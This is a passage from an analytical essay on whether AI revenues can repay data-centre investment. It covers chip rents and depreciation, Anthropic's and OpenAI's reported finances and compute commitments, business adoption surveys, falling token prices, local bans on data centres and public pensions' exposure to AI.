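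Fairly small differences in rent greatly change how long a chip must last to recover its cost. Suppose an H100 and its share of a server cost $40,000, running it costs 60 cents an hour, and customers rent it 80% of the time. At $3.28 an hour, the owner recovers the cost and earns a 10% return in under three years. At $2.74 it takes about three and a half years, and at $2 almost six and a half. As rents change, an assumed six-year life can therefore look cautious in one year and too long in another.

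### What the shortage proves

The shortage was visible well before the autumn. Low (2026) described frequent outages at Anthropic, which had begun to ration computing power at busy times. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products. In late March, OpenAI's business customers and developers were processing 15 billion tokens a minute, up from six billion in October (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write). Amazon's own AI chips had nearly sold out by April, and customers had already reserved much of a version due in 2027.

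In October the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power* that companies were still struggling to find enough computing power and that prices were rising. This is good evidence that old chips are useful today. It also weakens the idea that a chip loses most of its value as soon as Nvidia releases a better one.

It is much weaker evidence of what rents will be in 2031, when companies will still be counting on the chips they buy now. Rents fell by about three-quarters within two years of the 2023 shortage, and the hyperscalers plan to spend far more on new supply this time.

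How long old chips keep earning depends largely on whether the shortage of chips or the shortage of power connections ends first. While new chips are hard to get, owners keep old ones running. If chips become plentiful but power connections remain scarce, owners will have good reason to remove old chips and use the power for new ones. Older data centres that can't power or cool the newest racks may keep their old chips longer, but they will have to compete on price with far more efficient sites.

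### What earlier booms left behind

British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. But companies built roughly 6,200 miles of the lines that Parliament had authorised from 1844 to 1846. That is more than half the length of today's network, and many of those lines carried trains for a century or more.

Optical fibre also outlasted its first owners. By some estimates, less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use in 2002. That January, the network builder Global Crossing went bankrupt with $22.4 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million. In 2011 a rival bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debt. The cables were still useful, and engineers could make them carry far more data by replacing the equipment at each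 end.

In a data centre, the building and power connection are like the cable and the chips are like the equipment at each end, but the costs are divided differently. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus. If that equipment is worthless after six years and the rest lasts 20, about 22% of the original investment is left at the six-year mark. A railway that lasts 40 years would still have 85% left at that point.

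Meta's accounts show a similar split. At the end of 2025, Meta had $98 billion of servers and network equipment, at original cost, and $56 billion of finished buildings. These figures understate spending on computers over time, because a building that lasts 20 years needs three or four sets of them.

The buildings may not stay useful for as long as their owners expect, either. Microsoft extended the accounting life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25 in July 2026, according to CFO Dive. On a $10 billion building, that lowers yearly depreciation from $667 million to $400 million. The structures will probably stand for 25 years, but new generations of chips may need expensive changes to the power supply and cooling.

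A bust in the next few years would come before most of the chips had worn out. By Vanguard's figures, about four-fifths of the hyperscalers' spending from 2025 to 2027 will come in 2026 and 2027. If demand collapsed at the end of 2027, the market would be full of chips less than two years old. Their long physical life, which helps owners during a shortage, would then keep rental prices low for years.

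## How much do businesses and consumers pay today?

The best evidence of what customers pay for AI comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports, based on Reuters' reading of a draft, that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. Operating costs were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, leaving an operating loss of $8.06 billion.

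The net loss for 2025 was far larger, at $42 billion, but about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors had given Anthropic money that could later convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it might owe them, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The same effect accounts for $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss that ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports for the first nine months of 2026. The operating loss is therefore a better guide to whether customers cover the costs.

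Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added results for the third quarter. Revenue was $17.0 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when it had grown 144%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and recorded a non-cash expense of $2.0 billion for matching its employees' donations.

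The quarter was therefore less bad than the loss suggests. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, by Sacra's figures. But prices seemed to be under pressure, since cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Much of this revenue could disappear quickly. In the first half of 2026, about 80% came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In 2025, nearly a quarter came from two customers.

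### What Anthropic owes if it uses less

In the September draft, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on infrastructure from six partners. About 80% of that was either non-cancellable or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. By November, its purchase commitments and leases had reached $895.4 billion, partly because the new total covers more contracts.

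Anthropic's firmest spending commitments are to three cloud companies. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays as the companies deliver the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

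Suppose a lab expects $20 billion of revenue next year and promises to spend $10 billion on computing, but customers pay only $12 billion and the lab needs only $6 billion of computing. After paying the promised $10 billion, the lab has $2 billion left for wages and everything else, compared with $6 billion if it could rent computing by the day.

Other contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven large deals and finds that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of it, or $441 billion. By June, however, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

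Anthropic can pay its commitments for a while even if its growth stops. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than its annualised revenue of $68 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). These funds together would cover three years of computing at $70 billion a year, but the yearly bill will rise as new data centres open.

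### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from leaks and investor briefings. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion, an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, according to audited accounts reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is more than OpenAI received from its customers. Investors covered the shortfall.

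Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives the latest results for both labs.

| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.2 | +2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Result as a share of revenue | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

*2026, billions of dollars. The adjusted results leave out pay in shares and, at Anthropic, charitable donations.*

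OpenAI's share-based pay was a further $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's loss is growing more slowly than its revenue, but it still spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns. It has delayed going public until 2027 and is raising money privately instead. The first part of that funding round raised $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about as much as OpenAI's adjusted loss for one quarter.

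OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Over 100 million of them, or about 8%, pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Consumers and businesses each bring in about half of revenue. If all the paying users were consumers, they would pay an average of about $16 a month each. Across all users, consumer revenue is less than $17 a year per person. Advertising adds little so far, and in August was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

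OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, which implies a rise from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion. Consumer revenue would then have grown from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so businesses supplied roughly three-quarters of the total increase.

OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth $730 billion, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The total is about 18 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Most of these contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would owe if it needed less computing power.

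### What is left after answering a request

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. For an AI lab, most of that cost is running chips to answer customers' requests. Anthropic reported $2.4 billion in direct costs on $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, a gross margin of about 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presents this as an answer to people who doubted the business. The margin suggests that Anthropic isn't selling its answers below cost, but answering customers takes up only a small part of its computing.

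| Costs taken off Anthropic's revenue | Cost | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 2.4 | 85% |
| All computing and infrastructure | 8.9 | 45% |
| All operating costs | 17.0 | −4% |

*First half of 2026, billions of dollars.*

In June, before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated from computing data that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44%. That is close to the middle row of the table, so the estimate probably counted much of the computing that Anthropic treats as research. Kahn gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research alone. That is more than the whole computing bill, so it presumably includes other research costs, such as wages.

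The difference between the first two rows matters to data centre owners. Nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's computing spending went on work other than serving customers, mostly training and research. Cutting that work would raise Anthropic's profit but reduce its payments to suppliers.

A lab's margin also depends on whether it includes the cost of serving free users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, and eight of them pay $16 a month. Each paying user costs $5 a month to serve, and each free user costs 50 cents. The paying users bring in $128 and cost $40, so the margin on them is 69%. Serving the free users costs another $46, which lowers the overall margin to 33%. A lab that records free use as a marketing expense can report the higher figure. The difference matters much more at OpenAI, where over nine in ten users pay nothing, than at a lab that sells mainly to businesses.

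Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a business buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, which keeps $20 and passes $80 to the lab. Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's $20 as a cost. OpenAI counts only the $80 on some of these sales. This is why two figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue circulated in the autumn. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), OpenAI told investors it was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, but investors had reached about $70 billion by adding partners' sales to make the figure comparable with Anthropic's.

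### AI sales at the largest companies

The hyperscalers publish much less about AI than Anthropic does. Microsoft told investors in April 2026 that its AI business had passed $37 billion in annualised revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's cloud division had annualised AI revenue of more than $15 billion in the first quarter. Neither company published a breakdown that separates ordinary customers from AI labs. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 were large enough to make up a big part of the $37 billion, if Microsoft counts them.

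Alphabet gives growth rates for its AI products but no total in dollars. Its cloud revenue combines Anthropic's rent for computing power, sales of Alphabet's own Gemini models, and sales of ordinary storage and databases. Any figure for what outside customers pay Alphabet for AI is therefore an inference.

Meta earns its return on AI mostly through advertising. In July 2025 it said that a new AI model for choosing advertisements had raised purchases and other responses by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. If revenue rose in proportion, Meta would gain $6–10 billion a year, based on its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The actual gain could be smaller, because advertisers may have kept some of the benefit, or larger, because Meta has made other improvements since. Meta and Google together sold roughly $490 billion of advertising in 2025, so a 5% increase from AI would be worth about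 $25 billion a year.

### Counting each dollar once

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a program that checks contracts. The program's maker pays $60 of that to an AI lab, and the lab pays $35 to a cloud company. The three companies' revenues add up to $195, but only $100 came from outside the industry. The table below would show $60 under the lab, $40 under the program's maker and nothing under the cloud company. It leaves out all chip sales and the rent that labs pay for computing, which Anthropic alone was paying at an annual rate of $39 billion.

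| Annualised revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including sales through clouds | 68 | 68 | 82 | Disclosed |
| OpenAI's own share of its sales | 40 | 40 | 50 | Reported from investor briefings |
| Partners' share of OpenAI's sales | 10 | 16 | 20 | Inferred |
| Other AI sales by Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon | 15 | 35 | 60 | Inferred |
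| Other start-ups, after what they pay the labs | 5 | 8 | 16 | Inferred |
| Extra advertising at Meta and Google | 0 | 25 | 50 | Inferred |
| Less AI companies' purchases from the labs | −12 | −6 | 0 | Inferred |
| **Total** | **126** | **186** | **278** | |

*Billions of dollars a year.*

The high figures for the labs allow for their growth during the quarter. OpenAI's revenue averaged an annual rate of $40 billion over the quarter but had reached about $50 billion by the end. Anthropic grew at nearly the same pace, so its annual rate had probably reached about $82 billion. The partners' share comes from the $20 billion that investors added to OpenAI's figure. In the middle column, that amount is scaled down to the quarter's average.

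The figure in the fourth row is largely a judgement. Microsoft's and Amazon's totals together were $52 billion in the spring, and both have probably grown since. Alphabet's sales would add to that. The figure has to exclude rent from the labs, and sales of Claude and OpenAI's models that already appear higher in the table.

A headline on The Information, published no later than May, put Anthropic's and OpenAI's share of AI start-ups' revenue at 89%. At the labs' current sales, that leaves about $13 billion for the other start-ups. The middle column assumes that these pay $5 billion of it to the labs. The last deduction is needed because some of Anthropic's revenue comes from inside the industry. Zinner reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy its models for their own work and products.

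The total of about $186 billion is therefore a rough estimate. Only the two labs' $108 billion is based on figures from the companies themselves. The advertising gain and the hyperscalers' other sales account for over 60% of the gap between the low and high totals. The advertising gain is the harder of the two to estimate, because nobody can observe what Meta and Google would have earned without AI. The table also leaves out Chinese companies and most consulting work.

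Nvidia's sales were running at $463 billion a year, about two and a half times what customers were paying for AI, though AI customers have several years to cover the cost of those chips.

### How fast revenue would have to grow

Under the assumptions in the earlier $1,000 billion example, customers would have to pay about $940 billion a year to repay what the hyperscalers spend from 2025 to 2027. If AI accounts for 70% of that spending, AI customers would have to pay about $660 billion a year. Repaying the larger published investment totals, which run to 2030 or later, would take between $2.1 trillion and $3.7 trillion a year. The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow each year from the middle estimate, with the rates for the high and low estimates in brackets.

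| Spending to repay | Revenue needed a year | Gap today | Growth to close it in 3 years | Growth to close it in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of hyperscalers' spending, 2025–27 | $0.66 trillion | $0.47 trillion | 52% (33–73%) | 29% (19–39%) |
| All of that spending | $0.94 trillion | $0.75 trillion | 72% (50–95%) | 38% (28–49%) |
| Lowest of the larger totals | $2.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion | 124% (96–155%) | 62% (50–76%) |
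| Highest of the larger totals | $3.7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | 171% (137–209%) | 82% (68–97%) |

For the first two rows, three years is the fairer test, because chips bought in 2025 will be near the end of their assumed five-year life by late 2029. But those rows exclude 2028 spending. If companies spend as much that year as in 2027, the $940 billion becomes about $1.4 trillion, and revenue has to almost double every year for three years. Five years is a fairer test for the larger totals, because they include equipment that companies haven't ordered yet.

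These rates assume that half of customers' money is left to repay investors. That looks optimistic given Anthropic's accounts, which show that it spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter. If data-centre owners keep two-thirds of that after paying for electricity, staff and repairs, investors receive about 39% of what customers pay. The revenue needed then rises from $940 billion to about $1.2 trillion, and the three-year growth rate from 72% to 87%.

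The labs have been growing much faster than any of these rates. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue rose by 48% in the third quarter alone and was about five times its level a year earlier. But Anthropic's quarterly growth has just fallen by two-thirds, from 144% to 47%. Another fall of the same proportion would bring it to about 15%. Revenue across the whole industry would then have to keep growing at about that rate, 13–16% a quarter, until late 2031 to close the gap on the larger totals in five years.

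## What would make customers pay enough?

Customers would have to pay $660–940 billion a year by about late 2029, three and a half to five times what they pay for AI now, to repay what the hyperscalers spend from 2025 to 2027. They will pay that much only if AI earns or saves them more than it costs. When economists asked companies last winter, most hadn't yet noticed a gain.

### Do companies gain enough?

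For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut jobs by 0.7%.

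The averages may be too low, because executives chose from five broad answers and the economists counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. Even a firm that had doubled its sales per employee would have counted as a 7.5% gain. The executives also answered before most of 2026's growth in AI sales.

Experiments on single tasks, such as writing or customer support, have found much larger gains. These can shrink to almost nothing across a whole firm if staff seldom use AI. The executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled what they got done in that time, it would add less than 4% to their output over a 40-hour week.

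American executives expected the largest productivity gain, 2.25%. Across an economy of $32 trillion, that would be worth about $720 billion a year. If customers paid half of that to AI suppliers, the rest of the revenue suppliers need beyond that $360 billion would have to come from consumers, advertisers and other countries.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise American productivity. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that it will add at most 0.66% over ten years, and another that it could add 1.5 percentage points every year. The two estimates measure productivity differently, but applied to today's economy, the first gain would be worth about $0.2 trillion a year after a decade and the second about $5 trillion. Customers could pay the $2.1–3.7 trillion a year that the larger investment plans require only if the gain were much closer to the second estimate.

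A separate survey of nearly 750 executives, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found more hopeful results. According to its *AI Survey Appendix*, AI raised productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, and executives expected 3.0% in 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and planned to invest $35,000 in AI, or about $300 per employee. If an employee costs $80,000 a year, a 3% gain is worth $2,400, so such a firm could pay several times more for AI and still gain. However, a few enthusiastic firms can raise the average, and the median firm may gain much less than 3%.

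Newer figures come from Ramp, whose cards and software American businesses use to pay their bills. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in October 2026. The July figures in the table come from Kharazian's earlier post, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

| Businesses in Ramp's data | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by AI spending | $7,400 | $10,200 |
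| Top 10% | $650 | $801 |
| Median | $11.95 | $16.32 |

*AI spending per employee per month. Ramp later raised the first July figure to about $8,000.*

In Ramp's data, the top 1% of businesses supply about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies. Most of these businesses are start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The main sign of AI spreading further is customer support, whose share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

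Most of this use still depends on staff being at work. If AI agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) puts Sunday's share at 6.3% in the third quarter, down from 9.8% in late 2025 and close to its share of ordinary card payments. This suggests that few companies have handed whole jobs to AI. Depending on staff doesn't strictly limit use, however, because one employee can start many agents on a Monday.

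Savings have disappointed some buyers too. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% had cut costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But a saving of 5% can easily exceed the price of the AI that produced it, so the AI may still have been worth buying.

### Use has to outgrow falling prices

If the price of a token falls by 70% in a year, customers pay 30 cents for what used to cost a dollar, so they must use 3.3 times as many tokens (1 / 0.3) to keep revenue level. Reaching $940 billion in three years requires revenue to grow by 72% a year. If prices kept falling by 70% a year, customers would have to use 5.7 times as many tokens each year as the year before (1.72 / 0.3).

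Epoch AI, a research group, found that the cost of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across the tests it examined, the fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year. These figures track the lowest price for answers of a fixed quality. Many customers move to better models instead, so the prices they pay fall more slowly.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) reports that two indexes of average prices fell faster than that in 2026. The index from the data firm Silicon Data covers a broad mix of models, while Ramp's covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The table's last row comes from EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

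| Measure | Period | Fall in price | Use needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest models (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | One year | 47% | 1.9 times |
| Middle class of models (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | One year | 36% | 1.6 times |
| Silicon Data's index (Phillips) | Late May to October 2026 | 54% | 2.2 times |
| Ramp's index (Phillips) | Late February to October 2026 | 48% | 1.9 times |
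| Paid use of large models (EconoTimes) | October to November 2026 | 39% | 1.6 times |

In November, use rose by 79%, more than the 64% needed to offset the lower price, and spending grew by 8%, compared with 40% in October. EconoTimes doesn't name the source of these figures, but they show that a large rise in use can bring only a small rise in revenue when prices fall.

The average price can also fall even if no seller cuts prices. Suppose a company buys 10 million tokens from an advanced model for $50, then starts sorting its email with a cheap model, which uses another 40 million tokens for $10. Its average price per million tokens falls 76%, from $5 to $1.20, but its spending rises 20%. Something like this probably happened in November, when customers made more use of two cheap Chinese models, from Tencent and DeepSeek. Agents also lower the average, because they reread the same material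 many times and sellers charge less for text that a model has already processed.

Ramp's data suggest that many American businesses are replacing expensive AI models with cheaper ones rather than using both. Some have made a cheaper model the default for all staff, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Token use kept rising in August and September, but spending on tokens was flat. Businesses' AI spending rose by 1.65% in October, while growth of 72% a year would require about 4.6% a month.

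A price cut raises total spending on AI only if use grows proportionately more than the price falls. Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that the paradox concerns the amount used, while investors need dollars. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that use was not very sensitive to price overall. However, much of its evidence concerns customers choosing between models, which doesn't show how much more AI customers would buy if all models became cheaper.

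The slowdown in Ramp's figures is hard to reconcile with the 48% rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter. Some of that growth may have come in June and July. The labs also sell to consumers, foreign customers and large companies that don't use Ramp. Ramp itself sells tools for controlling AI costs. Its figures are therefore more an early warning than a measure of the whole market, and the labs' fourth-quarter results will be a better test.

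### Can sellers keep a margin?

A seller's profit can fall even if its revenue holds steady. Suppose a lab charges $1 for a million tokens that cost it 40 cents to produce. Competition then forces the price down to 60 cents, while better software lowers the cost to 30 cents. Token sales must rise to 1.67 times their original volume to keep revenue steady, but they must double to keep gross profit steady, because the lab now makes 30 cents on each million tokens instead of 60.

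OpenAI and Anthropic have been cutting prices to compete with each other. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that between the start of August and early September, the average price businesses paid fell by 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents per million tokens, and by 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another within a month. A third competitor, SpaceXAI, was selling to 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data by October, up from 4.1% in September.

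Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, attributes part of the fall in its index to customers moving to these models. Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses used them, or 6.4% of those that pay for AI. These figures are probably too high, because Ramp counted every business that used a service offering both open and closed models. Hou and Ramp can both be right if a few very heavy users have switched. Open models can also hold prices down without winning many customers, because buyers can threaten to switch to them.

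Customers still pay extra for quality. The most advanced models accounted for 69.5% of businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic in October, up from 67.7% in September. The OpenRouter study also found heavy use of expensive models for important work. A lab can therefore keep a good margin while its best model is clearly ahead, but it has to keep paying for research to keep that lead.

Phillips goes further and argues that AI costs more to supply than customers pay for it, and that the gap widens as token prices fall and chip rents rise. Some labs' total costs do exceed what customers pay, but the cost of producing each answer does not. The rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 10.9% in November, but if better software doubled the number of tokens the chip produced per hour over the same period, each token would cost about 45% less. Anthropic's 85% gross margin also suggests a profit on each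 answer.

Cheap models threaten data centre owners less than they threaten the labs. Open-weight models also need chips, so owners can rent to whoever runs them, as long as total demand for computing doesn't fall. But owners are still at risk, because their largest tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, need healthy margins to pay for the computing they have promised to rent.

### Software budgets are too small

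The table compares the revenue needed with three budgets that could supply it. The sizes are approximate.

| Budget | Yearly size | Share needed for $0.94 trillion | Share needed for $3.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, worldwide | $1.4 trillion | 67% | 264% |
| Advertising, worldwide | $1 trillion | 94% | 370% |
| Pay and benefits, United States | $16 trillion | 6% | 23% |

Even if AI companies took all the money that customers now spend on software, they would earn less than $3.7 trillion. So far they have taken a small part of it. According to Tropic, which helps companies buy software, specialist AI sellers received 5% of large companies' spending in July 2026, up from 1.4% in January 2025.

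Payroll is a much larger budget, and a few companies already spend as much on AI per employee as many workers earn. The top 1% in Ramp's data spend about $122,000 a year per employee. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year, about twice what these companies spend per employee.

The United States has roughly 160 million employees. If their employers alone had to supply $940 billion, they would need to spend about $490 a month on each. That is 30 times what the median business in Ramp's data spends, but less than two-thirds of what the top 10% spend. But most people don't do work that uses so much AI. A company may gain from spending $800 a month on tokens for a programmer, but it would struggle to use that many for a nurse or a lorry driver.

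Companies can pay for AI by employing fewer people or by getting more from the same staff. The job cuts that executives forecast last winter won't raise enough. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that the 0.7% cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. At $80,000 a job, that frees about $140 billion a year. Most of the money would have to come from extra output or much deeper job cuts.

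Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that AI was the most common reason American employers gave for job cuts in April 2026, for the second month in a row. It also reports that technology companies announced 33,361 cuts that month. Employers' stated reasons are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because AI is a convenient explanation for cuts a company would have made anyway.

### If AI replaces the people who buy things

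One objection to deeper job cuts is that people who lose their wages stop buying what companies sell. In February 2026, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* presented this objection as a fictional look back from June 2028, which it called "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, AI works as well as its makers hope. Companies replace well-paid office staff, who then spend less and fall behind on their mortgages. Other companies lose sales, so they cut more staff and buy more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 38% from its 2026 peak, according to Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity*.

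Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply within days, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the firm accused the essay of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals. One of those fundamentals is that when a company stops paying a wage, somebody else receives the money.

Suppose a company replaces five clerks, paid $400,000 a year in total, with AI that costs $150,000 a year. The AI supplier receives $150,000 of the clerks' former pay, and the company keeps the other $250,000, which it can pay to shareholders or pass on to customers through lower prices. Total income is unchanged. But if the clerks spent 90% of their pay and the new recipients spend only half, yearly spending falls from $360,000 to $200,000. Spending recovers if the clerks find other work, if the recipients invest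 the rest, for example in new data centres, or if lower interest rates encourage other people to borrow and spend.

The scenario is possible, but it requires companies to replace staff faster than those people can find new jobs and faster than governments and central banks can respond. Unemployment of 10.2% would be about six percentage points above its level in early 2026. American executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 1.2% over three years. Yotzov and colleagues add that these forecasts leave out jobs at new companies and jobs created when higher profits, higher wages or lower prices give people more to spend. Employees in their American survey expected AI to increase jobs at their firms by 0.5%.

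A milder version of the objection still matters for AI revenue. Companies that replace staff with AI may pay more for it, while the people they lay off may cancel their own subscriptions and respond to fewer advertisements. Some of the new business revenue would then make up for lost consumer revenue instead of adding to the total.

### Subscribers and advertisers

OpenAI's consumer revenue is running at about $20 billion a year. To reach $100 billion from subscriptions at $20 a month, it would need about 420 million subscribers, or 35% of its weekly users, compared with 8% now. Few popular free services have persuaded that many people to pay.

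Advertising could bring in money from the other users. An extra $80 billion a year would be about $67 per weekly user. Meta earned about $57 for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users in 2025, so the target is high but not absurd for a service that people consult before they buy things. In August, however, OpenAI's advertising was bringing in only about $1 billion a year.

Much of that money would also come from other companies that are building data centres. If a shoe shop moves $1,000 of advertising from Google's search engine to ChatGPT, the industry as a whole has no extra money to repay its investors. Advertising adds to the industry's revenue only if AI makes advertisements effective enough for companies to increase their budgets, or if companies move spending from television, newspapers and other media.

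### Will towns let companies build?

Customers who want to pay more can't if there is no computing power to sell them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, backing restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters worried about electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and about pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

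Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, an eighth of what Van Nieuwerburgh's typical AI campus draws. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were only advisory.

A company refused by one town can try another, so these votes will probably delay projects and raise their cost more often than stop them. State-wide limits would be harder to avoid. Ohio has the fifth most projects of any state, and 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

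Limits on building can either raise or lower the industry's revenue. Suppose data centres sell 100 units of computing at $10 each, for $1,000. If builders add 50 units and the price has to fall to $6 to sell them all, revenue drops to $900, and a ban on new building would have left the owners better off. If the price falls only to $8, revenue rises to $1,200, and a ban would have cost the industry $200.

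The second case looks closer to the present, because chip rents are still rising and customers want more computing than they can get. In a glut, the same limits would protect companies whose data centres were already open, but not a company that had bought chips and had nowhere to plug them in. A one-year delay also raises the revenue needed by about a tenth, and the chips may be out of date before they bring in any revenue.

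## How much pension saving is tied to AI?

If customers pay too little for AI, some of the loss will fall on people who never chose to invest in it. American state and local pension funds had between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion in AI-related companies at the end of June 2026, according to *Equable Analysis* (2026) by Equable Institute, a non-profit that studies public pensions. That was 9–11% of the funds' $6.42 trillion of assets. The Census Bureau (2026) counts more than 37 million people in these plans. Most of the plans are defined-benefit pensions, which promise a set income in retirement.

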